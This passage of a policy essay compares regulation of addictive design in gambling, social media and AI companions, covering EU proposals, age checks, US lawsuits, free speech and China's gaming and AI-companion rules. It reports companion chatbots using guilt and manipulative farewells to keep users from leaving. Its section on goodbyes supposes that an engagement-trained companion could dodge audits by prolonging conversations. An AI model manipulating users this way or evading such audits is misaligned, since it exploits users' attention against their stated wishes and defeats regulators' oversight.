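The proposal also helps with counting lost time, a recurring problem in the comparison with gambling. Sibony and colleagues point out that it would treat continuing to use a service as a "transactional decision", the same legal category as a purchase. Consumer law could then apply to a person who stays too long as well as to one who pays too much. The Commission's impact assessment estimates benefits of €13.7 billion a year including the value of lost time, according to 张, and €88.4 billion in avoided financial losses over 2025 to 2035. If those figures are comparable, time makes up more than a third of the annual benefit, but this is a forecast that assumes the measures work.

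An off switch may not achieve much if users have to look for it. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) argues in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, written for the campaign group European Digital Rights, that the proposal leaves too much responsibility with users. The record of voluntary gambling cards supports this, as does the tripling of self-exclusions when Norsk Tipping made its tools easier to find. Turning features off by default would probably protect many more people.

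### Whether single features cause addiction

European rules mostly name features one at a time, as if each caused some amount of addiction that a company could remove separately. ITIF (2026) objects that the Commission could cite no clinical evidence that the listed features cause addiction, and that social media addiction is not a recognized disorder. It adds that a definition based on "compulsive" or "excessive" use could apply to books and television.

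The opposite criticism is that lists of features are too narrow. Someone may scroll for hours because of the combination of an endless feed, good predictions about what they like, and a notification that brought them back. Their loneliness or boredom may matter as much as any of these. A company can remove one feature and adjust the others. *Breaking the extractive digital business model* (Domínguez de Olazábal and Penfrat, 2026), from European Digital Rights, proposes "structural fairness" as the core principle, which directs attention to the business model behind the features.

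*Addictive Design as an Unfair Commercial Practice* defines a "hyper-engaging dark pattern" as an interface that uses data analytics and behavioural traits to make people spend more time on a service, and argues that EU consumer law already prohibits it. This definition avoids a long list of features and would cover combinations of them. However, it might also cover a music app that recommends good songs, unless courts add a test of whether users want the extra time.

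The gambling research mostly supports the critics on causation. Nobody knows which of Britain's 2021 slots rules made a difference, and near misses, which are widely thought to keep people gambling, had little effect in careful experiments. But a regulator with good evidence about one feature, such as the manipulative farewell, can act on it without explaining addiction. A law should therefore list only a few features, each tied to experimental evidence, and add a broader duty that covers whatever features replace them.

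### Age limits and age checks

Australia has the best-known age limit. Since 10 December 2025, platforms such as Facebook and Instagram have had to take reasonable steps to stop under-16s from having accounts, or face penalties of up to A$49.5 million. Children and parents face no penalty. The limit applies to services for interaction between users, so it does not cover a companion app in which a child talks only to a chatbot.

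In January 2026, the Australian government reported that platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts. That is a large effect for a country of its size, but the figure measures compliance. Some children had several accounts, some will have opened new ones, and others can watch videos without logging in. The figure also does not measure whether children sleep better or feel less compelled to scroll.

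Other governments are following. According to 张, the UK plans a similar limit at 16 and hopes to have it in force by spring 2027. The EU plans to keep under-13s off social media (Kitson (2026), in *EU to make addictive app features easier to switch off*). American states have mostly tried narrower rules. California and New York passed laws against giving minors personalized "addictive" feeds without a parent's consent. Virginia's one-hour limit is closer to a default loss limit in gambling, because a parent can raise or lower it.

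All of these rules require a company to know who is a child, which it can only find out by checking adults too. Age checks do well on three of the five questions in the working test. Parliaments adopt them, voters can reverse them, and a single age for a whole category of products doesn't favour any opinion. They can also face serious court review. France's parliament passed a ban for under-15s in July 2026, but 张 reports that the Constitutional Council stopped it over free expression, privacy and the method of verifying age.

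Online age checks raise harder problems of data collection and burden on users. Bar staff who check a customer's age forget it within minutes, while a website that scans a passport can link the person's name to everything they later type. With an AI companion, this could include sexual fantasies or suicidal thoughts. Some adults will avoid a lawful product rather than take that risk, and others have no suitable identity document.

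A less intrusive way to check age is through a bank or government app, which can confirm that someone is over 18 without revealing their name to the website or learning which website requested the check. Australia requires platforms to offer an alternative to government identity documents and to destroy age data after using it. The Addictive Design Act would limit companies to data strictly necessary for determining age and require them to delete it within 24 hours of review. These are good protections, but the public has to trust companies to comply.

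A requirement to upload an identity document therefore fails the test where an anonymous proof of age would work about as well. This is a serious problem for the GUARD Act. According to MediaPost's *Bipartisan Bill Would Ban Chatbot 'Companions' For Minors*, the Senate bill would ban AI companions for minors and require chatbot companies to verify every user's age. Checking the age of everyone who asks a general chatbot for a recipe is hard to justify when the worry is about companions. An anonymous check for a clearly defined companion product could pass the test.

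A rule that covers everyone is often better because it requires no age check. If a manipulative farewell is objectionable, adults have no obvious need for it either. Legislators prefer rules for children because voters and courts accept them more readily, but the age checks mostly reduce adults' privacy.

### Lawsuits over addictive design

Courts can also order companies to pay damages when no legislature has set a standard. In March 2026 a Los Angeles court held Meta and Google liable for psychological harm to a young woman who had used their platforms since childhood, and awarded her $6 million. According to 张, testimony showed that she had spent up to 16 hours a day on social media as a teenager. Her lawyers also produced a 2015 document in which Meta staff discussed using teenagers' psychological weaknesses to keep them as users.

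The case focused on how the companies designed their products. Section 230, a 1996 federal law, generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post, but it offers less protection when the complaint is about the platform's own design.

Unlike a design rule, a lawsuit doesn't require a definition of addictive design that works for every product, and lawyers can obtain internal documents that a regulator may never see. But a lawsuit helps only after someone has suffered serious harm, and other companies don't learn from it exactly what to change. The verdict concerned one person, so it is weak evidence about what the platforms do to most users.

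Meta alone earns $6 million in well under an hour, so the threat comes from the number of similar claims. Four American states, including California and Colorado, are seeking penalties of $1.4 trillion from Meta, according to 张. Clay Calvert, a media law expert at the American Enterprise Institute, told reporters that a series of such verdicts would force companies to rethink their design if they stood. Whether they would stand is uncertain, because appeals could take years and will probably raise the First Amendment.

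### When an addictive product is also speech

Unlike a limit on slot machine stakes, a limit on feeds or chatbots may restrict speech, which the First Amendment protects. Much of the legal dispute is over which of two tests American courts should apply. A law that restricts speech because of its content normally has to pass "strict scrutiny", which few laws do. It must serve a compelling interest by the least restrictive means. A law that applies regardless of content faces an easier test, "intermediate scrutiny", and must serve an important interest without burdening much more speech than necessary.

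Eugene Volokh, a First Amendment scholar, argues that governments should not be allowed to regulate speech for being addictive. The case for this position starts with the fact that writers routinely try to make their work hard to put down. Novelists end chapters on cliffhangers, and television writers do the same before advertisements. People keep reading or watching because of what the work contains, so penalizing it for being too absorbing in practice penalizes its content. The Supreme Court took a similar view in 2011, when it struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors and did not accept that the games' interactivity justified weaker protection. A government with the power to restrict absorbing speech could also use that power against a popular political channel.

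The usual reply is that a state can regulate a feature and leave the content alone. Autoplay starts the next video whether it is about cooking or elections. Courts have partly accepted this reply:

- In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court said that platforms engage in protected expression when they select and order posts according to their own standards. It left open the status of feeds that respond solely to users' behaviour.
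- In September 2025, a federal appeals court refused to block most of California's law on addictive feeds for minors. It did block a rule about displaying the number of "likes", which it considered a restriction on content.
- In November 2025, another appeals court let Florida enforce its limits on children's accounts while a challenge continued. Florida's law covers platforms with features such as infinite scroll if at least 10% of their daily users under 16 average two hours a day or more.

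Depending on how courts answer the question left open in *Moody*, a feed that simply predicts what will keep someone watching might get less protection than a feed with an editorial policy, which would be strongly protected. That would make engagement-maximizing AI easier to regulate, but most real feeds combine an editorial policy with such predictions. The two appeals court rulings came early in the cases, so neither settled whether the laws are constitutional in every application.

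An AI companion's features are much harder to separate from its content, because they often consist of words. Connecticut's ban on "excessively praising" a minor requires someone to read the praise and decide whether it is excessive. DLA Piper raised a similar worry about a clause it quoted, which would have restricted companions that put validating a user's beliefs above factual accuracy. An attorney general could enforce such a clause only against companions that validate one political side's false beliefs. The enacted act doesn't contain that clause, so it is less open to the objection that it discriminates by viewpoint.

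Courts have not resolved whether a chatbot's output is speech. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida hearing a mother's lawsuit over her son's suicide declined to hold, at that stage of the case, that Character.AI's output was protected. The case later settled, so no appeals court reviewed the point. Even if a chatbot has no rights, its users may have a right to receive what it writes.

Matthew Lawrence, a law professor who studies addiction, argues that freedom of speech is valuable partly because it protects freedom of thought, and that a person who cannot stop using a product has lost some control over their own attention. A law against designs that create compulsion may therefore protect the same freedom that its opponents invoke. This answers the charge that any government interest in preventing addiction is just disapproval of what people choose to read.

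A censor could misuse Lawrence's argument, since governments have often claimed that propaganda or immoral books take over people's minds. The argument is most convincing when the user, not the state, decides what counts as a loss of control. Someone who types "I have to go" has made their wishes clear, and a law can support that decision without judging whether the conversation was worthwhile.

European courts have more freedom to balance free expression against health and consumer protection, so they are less likely to strike down the rules on autoplay or streaks. The French decision shows that this freedom has limits when a law keeps a whole age group off social media.

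### A worked proposal for goodbyes

The manipulative farewell is a good candidate for a first limit on AI companions, because there is experimental evidence about it and the user has already said what they want. A simple rule could have three parts:

1. When a user of any age says they want to end a conversation, the companion may say goodbye but may not give them a reason to stay.
2. For the next 24 hours, the app may not send messages in the companion's name unless the user asked for them.
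3. Messages that are part of a suicide protocol are exempt.

The rule would apply to companies whose companions have more than, say, 100,000 monthly users in the country. Regulators would need a metric that does not depend entirely on interpreting words. The company could give a small random group of users a neutral farewell written by the regulator, then compare them with everyone else:

Excess stay = average extra time after the app's own farewells − average extra time after the neutral farewell

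The farewell experiment can help set the limit. People stayed 16 seconds after a neutral farewell and an average of 60 seconds across the five manipulative ones, an excess of 44 seconds. In the audit, five apps used such tactics in 37.4% of their replies to goodbyes. If the effects were the same on those apps, their average excess stay would be about 16 seconds (0.374 × 44), with 26 seconds for PolyBuzz and 6 seconds for Chai. All five would therefore exceed a 5-second ceiling, though Chai only barely.

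Measuring small differences takes a lot of data. If the extra time has a standard deviation of two minutes, which is only a guess, the company would need about 28,000 goodbyes in each group to measure the excess to within two seconds. A popular app could collect that many quickly, but it would need several times more to reliably distinguish an excess of 6 seconds from one of 5.

A second test would cover smaller apps and borderline results. An independent laboratory would run 200 scripted conversations, as De Freitas and colleagues did, and repeat the test with new, secret scripts after each major update. If none of the replies to 200 goodbyes were manipulative, the true rate would probably be below 1.5%. Companies would report only averages and counts, so nobody's conversations would leave the app. A failed test would lead first to an order to fix the product, then to a fine based on revenue.

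The proposal does fairly well on the working test because it restricts the supplier, needs no age check and can expire after three years unless legislators renew it. In the United States, the first part would still face a challenge as a restriction on content. The best defence is probably *Rowan v. Post Office* (1970), in which the Supreme Court upheld a law that let people stop a company from sending them further mail. The householder chose whether to refuse the mail, just as the user here chooses whether to leave. The analogy is imperfect, because people chose to open the app and may return to it a minute later.

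The benefit might be small. Even the most effective tactic added less than two minutes, and nobody has shown that removing it makes people less lonely or less dependent. The government could test the rule by applying it to a random half of users for the first six months and comparing their total weekly use with everyone else's.

Companies could get around the rule in several ways. They could programme the app to recognize fewer messages as goodbyes, which the laboratory's scripts should reveal. They could also offer "clingy" characters as a choice, and lawmakers would have to decide whether an adult may ask for one. It seems reasonable to allow this only through a setting that the app never promotes.

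The evasion most likely to succeed would be to make users less likely to reach a goodbye. A companion trained for engagement could learn to begin a new story or confide a secret whenever a user's replies became shorter. Conversations would grow longer while excess stay remained at zero. The regulator should therefore also collect the average length of conversations and the share that end with a goodbye. If conversations became longer and goodbyes rarer soon after the rule began, the regulator would have good reason to examine what the company was training its companion to do.

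## Limits on gaming time and AI companions in China and South Korea

Elected governments have so far mainly asked chatbot companies to show reminders and to use restraint with children. China can go much further because it has no competitive elections or independent courts. It has spent years limiting how long children may play online games, and its record should help show whether a stronger state gets better results with products that are hard to stop using.

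### China's limits on gaming time

In November 2019, China limited under-18s to 1.5 hours of online gaming a day, or three hours on public holidays, and banned them from playing between 10 p.m. and 8 a.m. Since September 2021, it has allowed them to play only from 8 to 9 p.m. on Fridays, Saturdays, Sundays and public holidays. This cut the maximum in a week without a public holiday from 10.5 hours to three.

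Game companies are responsible for enforcing the limits. Players must register and log in under their real names, and each company must identify the minors and cut off their play. Companies have a strong reason to comply, because a game cannot legally be sold without a government licence, and the government has repeatedly paused approvals.

Zendle, Flick and colleagues tested the 2019 limits in *No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming* (*Nature Human Behaviour*, 2023), with far more data than most gambling researchers get. They used anonymous records from Unity, whose software many developers use to build games. The records covered 7.04 billion hours of play in China, over a million games and about 2.4 billion player profiles. China has fewer people than that, so many players must have had several profiles.

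The team compared the 11 weeks before the limits with the 11 weeks after. Both periods ended before the pandemic. The team defined heavy play as more than four hours a day on six days a week, which no minor could reach without breaking the limits. Reviewers later asked them to repeat the comparison for the 2021 limits.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| **2019 limits** | | |
| Profiles playing heavily in a given week | 0.77% | 0.88% |
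| Average play per profile per week | 1.64 hours | 1.76 hours |
| **2021 limits** | | |
| Profiles playing heavily in a given week | 0.44% | 0.60% |
| Average play per profile per week | 1.29 hours | 1.51 hours |

The limits probably did not cause these increases. Heavy play rose even more over the same weeks of 2019 in Belgium, Poland, Russia and several other countries. The team also followed 10,000 profiles that were active in all 22 weeks, including any that seemed to move abroad, since those players may have started using a virtual private network. These players did not play less after the limits either.

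The study's main weakness is that its data do not include players' ages. Tencent, China's largest games company, reported that minors accounted for 6.4% of play on its games in September 2020. If minors made up the same share of heavy players in Unity's data, a rule that stopped all of them would have cut the rate of heavy play only from 0.77% to about 0.72%. The rate varied much more than that from week to week, and the team had decided in advance to treat anything less than a twofold change in the odds as unimportant. The study could therefore have missed the effect even if the rule had stopped all heavy play by minors.

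Zendle and colleagues acknowledge that adults' play could have hidden a fall in gaming among minors, but they still think the most plausible explanation is that the policy did not work. This goes further than their data allow, because the study is good evidence that the limits did not change gaming as a whole but weak evidence about children. It also covers mostly games from small companies, which may have ignored the rule while Tencent complied. Some children may have moved from Tencent's games to those of smaller companies.

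### Surveys after the 2021 limits

Results from surveys of teenagers are more favourable. *Effect of online game policy on smartphone game play time* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 459 rural teenagers in September 2021 and again six and twelve months later. Their average reported gaming time fell from about 3.0 to 2.4 hours a week. Among the third who initially scored as addicted to their smartphones, it fell from 3.5 to 2.6 hours, and their average addiction score dropped below the cut-off for addiction.

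Yang and colleagues credit the policy, but the first survey began in the same month as the new limits, so it does not show how much these teenagers had played before. The study had no comparison group, and people chosen for their high scores tend to score lower next time anyway. Teenagers may also be reluctant to report play that breaks the rules.

The share of minors playing less than three hours a week rose from 68% in 2021 to 75% in 2022, according to a national report that the study cites. The other quarter still played for three hours or more, and three hours is normally the legal maximum. Children get around the limit by using their parents' identity documents, tricking relatives into passing a face scan, or borrowing or buying adults' accounts. In the addiction group, 45% did not own a smartphone, so many presumably played on a relative's phone, where an adult's account may already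 have been open.

The same report found that minors tended to spend more time on short videos once gaming was restricted. Similarly, some roulette players moved to slots after Britain's stake cut. Chinese children probably play somewhat less than they would without the limits, but there is no good evidence that they spend less time on screens or are better off.

### South Korea's curfew

South Korea, a democracy, tried a milder rule. From 2011, its "Cinderella law" banned companies from providing online games to under-16s between midnight and 6 a.m. The measured effect was small. Yang and colleagues cite a study in which teenagers' internet use fell only in the first two years, and Zendle and colleagues cite another analysis, which suggested that the curfew had not reduced playing time. Both studies relied on self-reported data.

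South Korea repealed the law in 2021 because it was outdated and largely ineffective. It covered computer games but exempted mobile games, which children increasingly played instead. A separate system that lets parents choose when their child can play remained in place. Zendle and colleagues suggest studying the repeal. This would help test whether the curfew worked, because night-time play should have risen afterwards if the curfew had been reducing it.

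The curfew passes most of the working test. An elected legislature adopted it, the Constitutional Court upheld it in 2014, and the legislature later removed it. It also did not favour any opinion. But it fails on the burden on users, because it overrode parents who were happy for a 15-year-old to play at 1 a.m. and achieved so little that the parental system would probably have protected children about as well.

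China's gaming limits fail more clearly. A government agency imposed them by notice, and voters cannot remove the government that keeps them. They also require every adult player to register under a real name so that companies can identify children. A daily limit that parents can change, like Virginia's, would be less restrictive, and nobody has shown that China's limits work better.

### China's rules for human-like AI

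China has since applied the same approach to AI companions. On 10 April 2026, the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet, and four other government bodies published the Interim Measures for the Administration of AI Anthropomorphic Interactive Services, which took effect on 15 July. The measures cover services offered to the public in China that imitate a person's personality, thinking and way of communicating to provide continuous emotional interaction. Customer service, work assistants, education and similar services are exempt unless they involve such interaction.

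According to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China Rolls Out Interim Regulations on AI Human-Like Interaction Services*, companies may not aim for their services to replace social interaction, control users' psychology or induce dependence. They also may not cater to users so excessively that they create dependence and damage users' real relationships. When a user asks to leave, the service must stop promptly and may not continue the interaction to keep them there. This rule would cover the manipulative farewells in the experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, and unlike Connecticut's law, it also protects adults.

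The company must remind users how long they have been on after two hours of continuous use, an hour earlier than the American laws require. If it notices signs of dependence, it must also remind users that they are talking to an AI. If a user expresses an intention to commit suicide, the company must offer help and promptly notify the user's guardian or emergency contact.

The strictest rules protect minors. Nobody may offer them virtual partners or relatives, and children under 14 need a guardian's consent for any other service the measures cover. Companies must identify minors and move them to a "minor mode" with time limits and parental controls.

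A company offering an AI companion service in China must assess its safety and report to the provincial regulator before launch, after major technical changes, and when it reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. The assessment covers crisis procedures, training data, the ages of users and how long they stay. App stores must check that companion apps have completed these steps, and refuse or remove apps that break the rules. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) puts the largest fine at RMB 200,000, or about $30,000. A large company could easily pay that, so losing the service is a much greater threat.

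The measures also control political content. A companion may not incite the overthrow of the socialist system, promote "historical nihilism" (roughly, accounts of the past that challenge the Communist Party's version) or contradict the "core socialist values". Its training data must also comply with those values.

### What changed from the draft

The Cyberspace Administration had published a draft in December 2025 and invited comments until late January. Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* translates the draft, so readers can compare the two texts.

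| Subject | Draft, December 2025 | Final measures, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Human-like AI with any emotional interaction | Only continuous emotional interaction |
| Minors | Companionship allowed with a guardian's consent | No virtual partners or relatives |
| Older people | No simulated relatives | Safety guidance and warnings |
| Suicidal users | A human takes over the conversation | The company helps and alerts a contact |
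| After two hours | A prompt to stop using the service | A reminder of the time spent |
| Training on users' chats | Separate consent always needed | Consent needed only for sensitive personal information |
| Emergency contacts | Required from minors and older people | Can be required from any user |
| Fines | None specified | Up to RMB 200,000 |

Several changes helped companies, particularly the one on training data. Singer and Sheehan (2026), in *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here’s What It’s Doing About Them*, had predicted that the government would soften the consent rule, because nearly all Chinese AI companies train on users' conversations. They also reported that the legal scholar Jeremy Daum objected to the human takeover because someone in distress who thought a conversation was private might get worse if a stranger suddenly joined it. The final text drops the takeover,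 although a call to a relative could be just as much of a shock.

Other changes made the measures more restrictive. The list of forbidden political content became longer and more explicit, with new references to subversion, historical nihilism and the core socialist values. A consultation can evidently improve technical rules in China, but this one did not loosen political control.

### The first months

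The largest companies acted before the deadline. Tencent's Yuanbao closed its user-built AI characters on 30 June, and ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen announced in early July that they would do the same around 15 July. According to Just Security's *China's First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* (2026), Doubao had about 345 million monthly users in March and Qwen about 166 million, although only some of those people used such characters.

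Some users had about ten days before they lost an AI character they had talked to for years. A few had modelled their character on a dead relative or partner. ABC News' *Chinese users of AI companions bereft after government tightens regulations* (2026) describes a woman who cried for days after losing her AI boyfriend. Fortune's *I still miss him* (2026) reports many complaints, though Just Security also mentions relieved parents.

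The measures did not ban companions for adults. The companies closed their characters apparently because they could not tell what "continuous emotional interaction" covered, and removing the feature was safer than risking a violation. A vague rule backed by a powerful regulator can lead companies to remove much more than the rule forbids. British bookmakers withdrew their roulette-like games just as quickly after a warning, but their customers could easily find another bet, while people attached to one character had no real substitute.

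It is also unclear how much companion use has fallen. ByteDance directed Doubao's users to Maoxiang, its own companion app, and smaller apps kept running. Maoxiang's minor mode leaves only four characters, all teachers or homework helpers. But its privacy policy of 15 July said only that the company "may" check ages, and a minor can still register with an adult's phone number or identity document. When the measures came out, the People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, had complained in a commentary that such modes were often a formality.

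The Chinese government thus got quick results from a few large companies, as it had with games. There appear to be no published data on whether anyone has become less dependent on AI companions, and it may be too early to expect any.

### The government's reasons and its critics

The Chinese government wants more AI companions. A national plan calls for developing them faster, and the measures encourage their use for childcare and for keeping older people company. According to an official explanation, the draft was meant to protect human dignity, prevent dependence and protect lives. The explanation cited American lawsuits over teenagers' suicides.

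*China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, cites a 2025 survey of more than 8,500 minors in which more than a fifth said they wanted to chat only with AI. This is worrying, but it does not show that AI caused the preference, since lonely children may be more drawn to chatbots.

Chinese supporters of the measures also raise concerns about business models, much as critics of gambling machines do. Chen Liang, a law dean quoted in Science and Technology Daily's *New Rules to Regulate Human-like AI Interactive Services* (2026), expects the measures to push companies away from "high user stickiness". In the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (2026), the researcher Xin Yanyan cites evidence that chatbots use guilt to stop people leaving. Xin accepts that the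 balance between protecting users and respecting their autonomy is still unsettled.

Zhang (2026), in *China's crackdown on AI companions won't fill the emotional void*, argues that the rules address only the surface of the problem and that the government should do more for people who seek comfort from AI. This seems right, since shutting down an AI character does not give its user a friend. But it does not show that companies should be free to encourage dependence.

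The legal scholars Dong Huijuan and Wang Bin support regulation but think the key concepts are poorly defined and the division of responsibility between companies is unclear. They also think the measures identify vulnerable people too crudely, and suggest considering mental state. That would protect a depressed 30-year-old better than a rule based on age, but companies would have to record or guess who is depressed.

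A technical standard could settle the scope of the measures. Singer and Sheehan describe a proposal by Hong Yanqing, a scholar who helps draft such standards. His proposal would count a conversation as emotional if two of three things were true: the AI actively recognizes the user's emotions, it adjusts its replies to them, and it writes in a structured, empathetic style. This definition is more precise than the measures, but it would probably also cover conversations in which a general assistant notices that someone is upset and answers kindly.

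### What a democracy could adopt

All of China's measures fail the working test as adopted, because government departments issued them without a legislative vote, courts cannot strike them down, and voters cannot replace the government responsible. The table therefore covers how each provision would do on the test if an elected parliament passed it and independent courts could review it.

| Provision | Main problem | Result on the test |
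|---|---|---|
| Stop promptly when a user asks to leave | Few | Passes |
| Reminder after two hours | Probably little effect | Passes |
| No design aimed at dependence | Vague wording | Passes if defined more narrowly |
| Safety assessment and app-store checks | Official discretion | Passes if limited to published design standards |
| No virtual partners for minors | Age checks on adults | Passes with anonymous proof of age |
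| Warnings when a user seems dependent | Monitoring of emotions | Passes if based only on time spent |
| Alerting a contact in a crisis | Disclosure of private conversations | Passes for adults only if they opt in |
| Real-name registration | Identity surveillance | Fails |
| Political limits on replies and training data | Favours some opinions | Fails outright |

The rule on leaving is the best candidate for a democracy to adopt because it restricts the company, requires no information about the user and does not depend on anything specific to China's political system.

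App-store checks could also fill the enforcement gap that weakened Belgium's loot-box ban. If app stores had to confirm that an AI companion had passed a published test, a regulator could enforce its rules against even a small foreign company. The test would have to concern design, such as how the app responds when a user says goodbye. China also requires an assessment whenever a service might affect national security or the public interest, which would let officials delay almost any chatbot they disliked.

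The crisis rule is harder to judge because it might save lives. But it requires the company to watch private conversations for signs of danger and to know whom to call. For some users, the emergency contact could be the violent partner they described in the conversation. A democracy could require companies to offer crisis services to everyone and let adults decide in advance whether to name a contact.

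Identity checks do the most damage when combined with the political rules. Latham & Watkins note that companion services must still follow China's earlier AI regulations, which require them to verify users' real identities. The new measures also require companies to keep network logs as the law provides. People who confide in a companion about their politics, religion or sexuality therefore have to assume that the state could identify them. The measures restrict sharing with third parties and let users delete their chats. These protections may work against advertisers but offer little against the government, because the ban on sharing has an exception for anything the law provides for.
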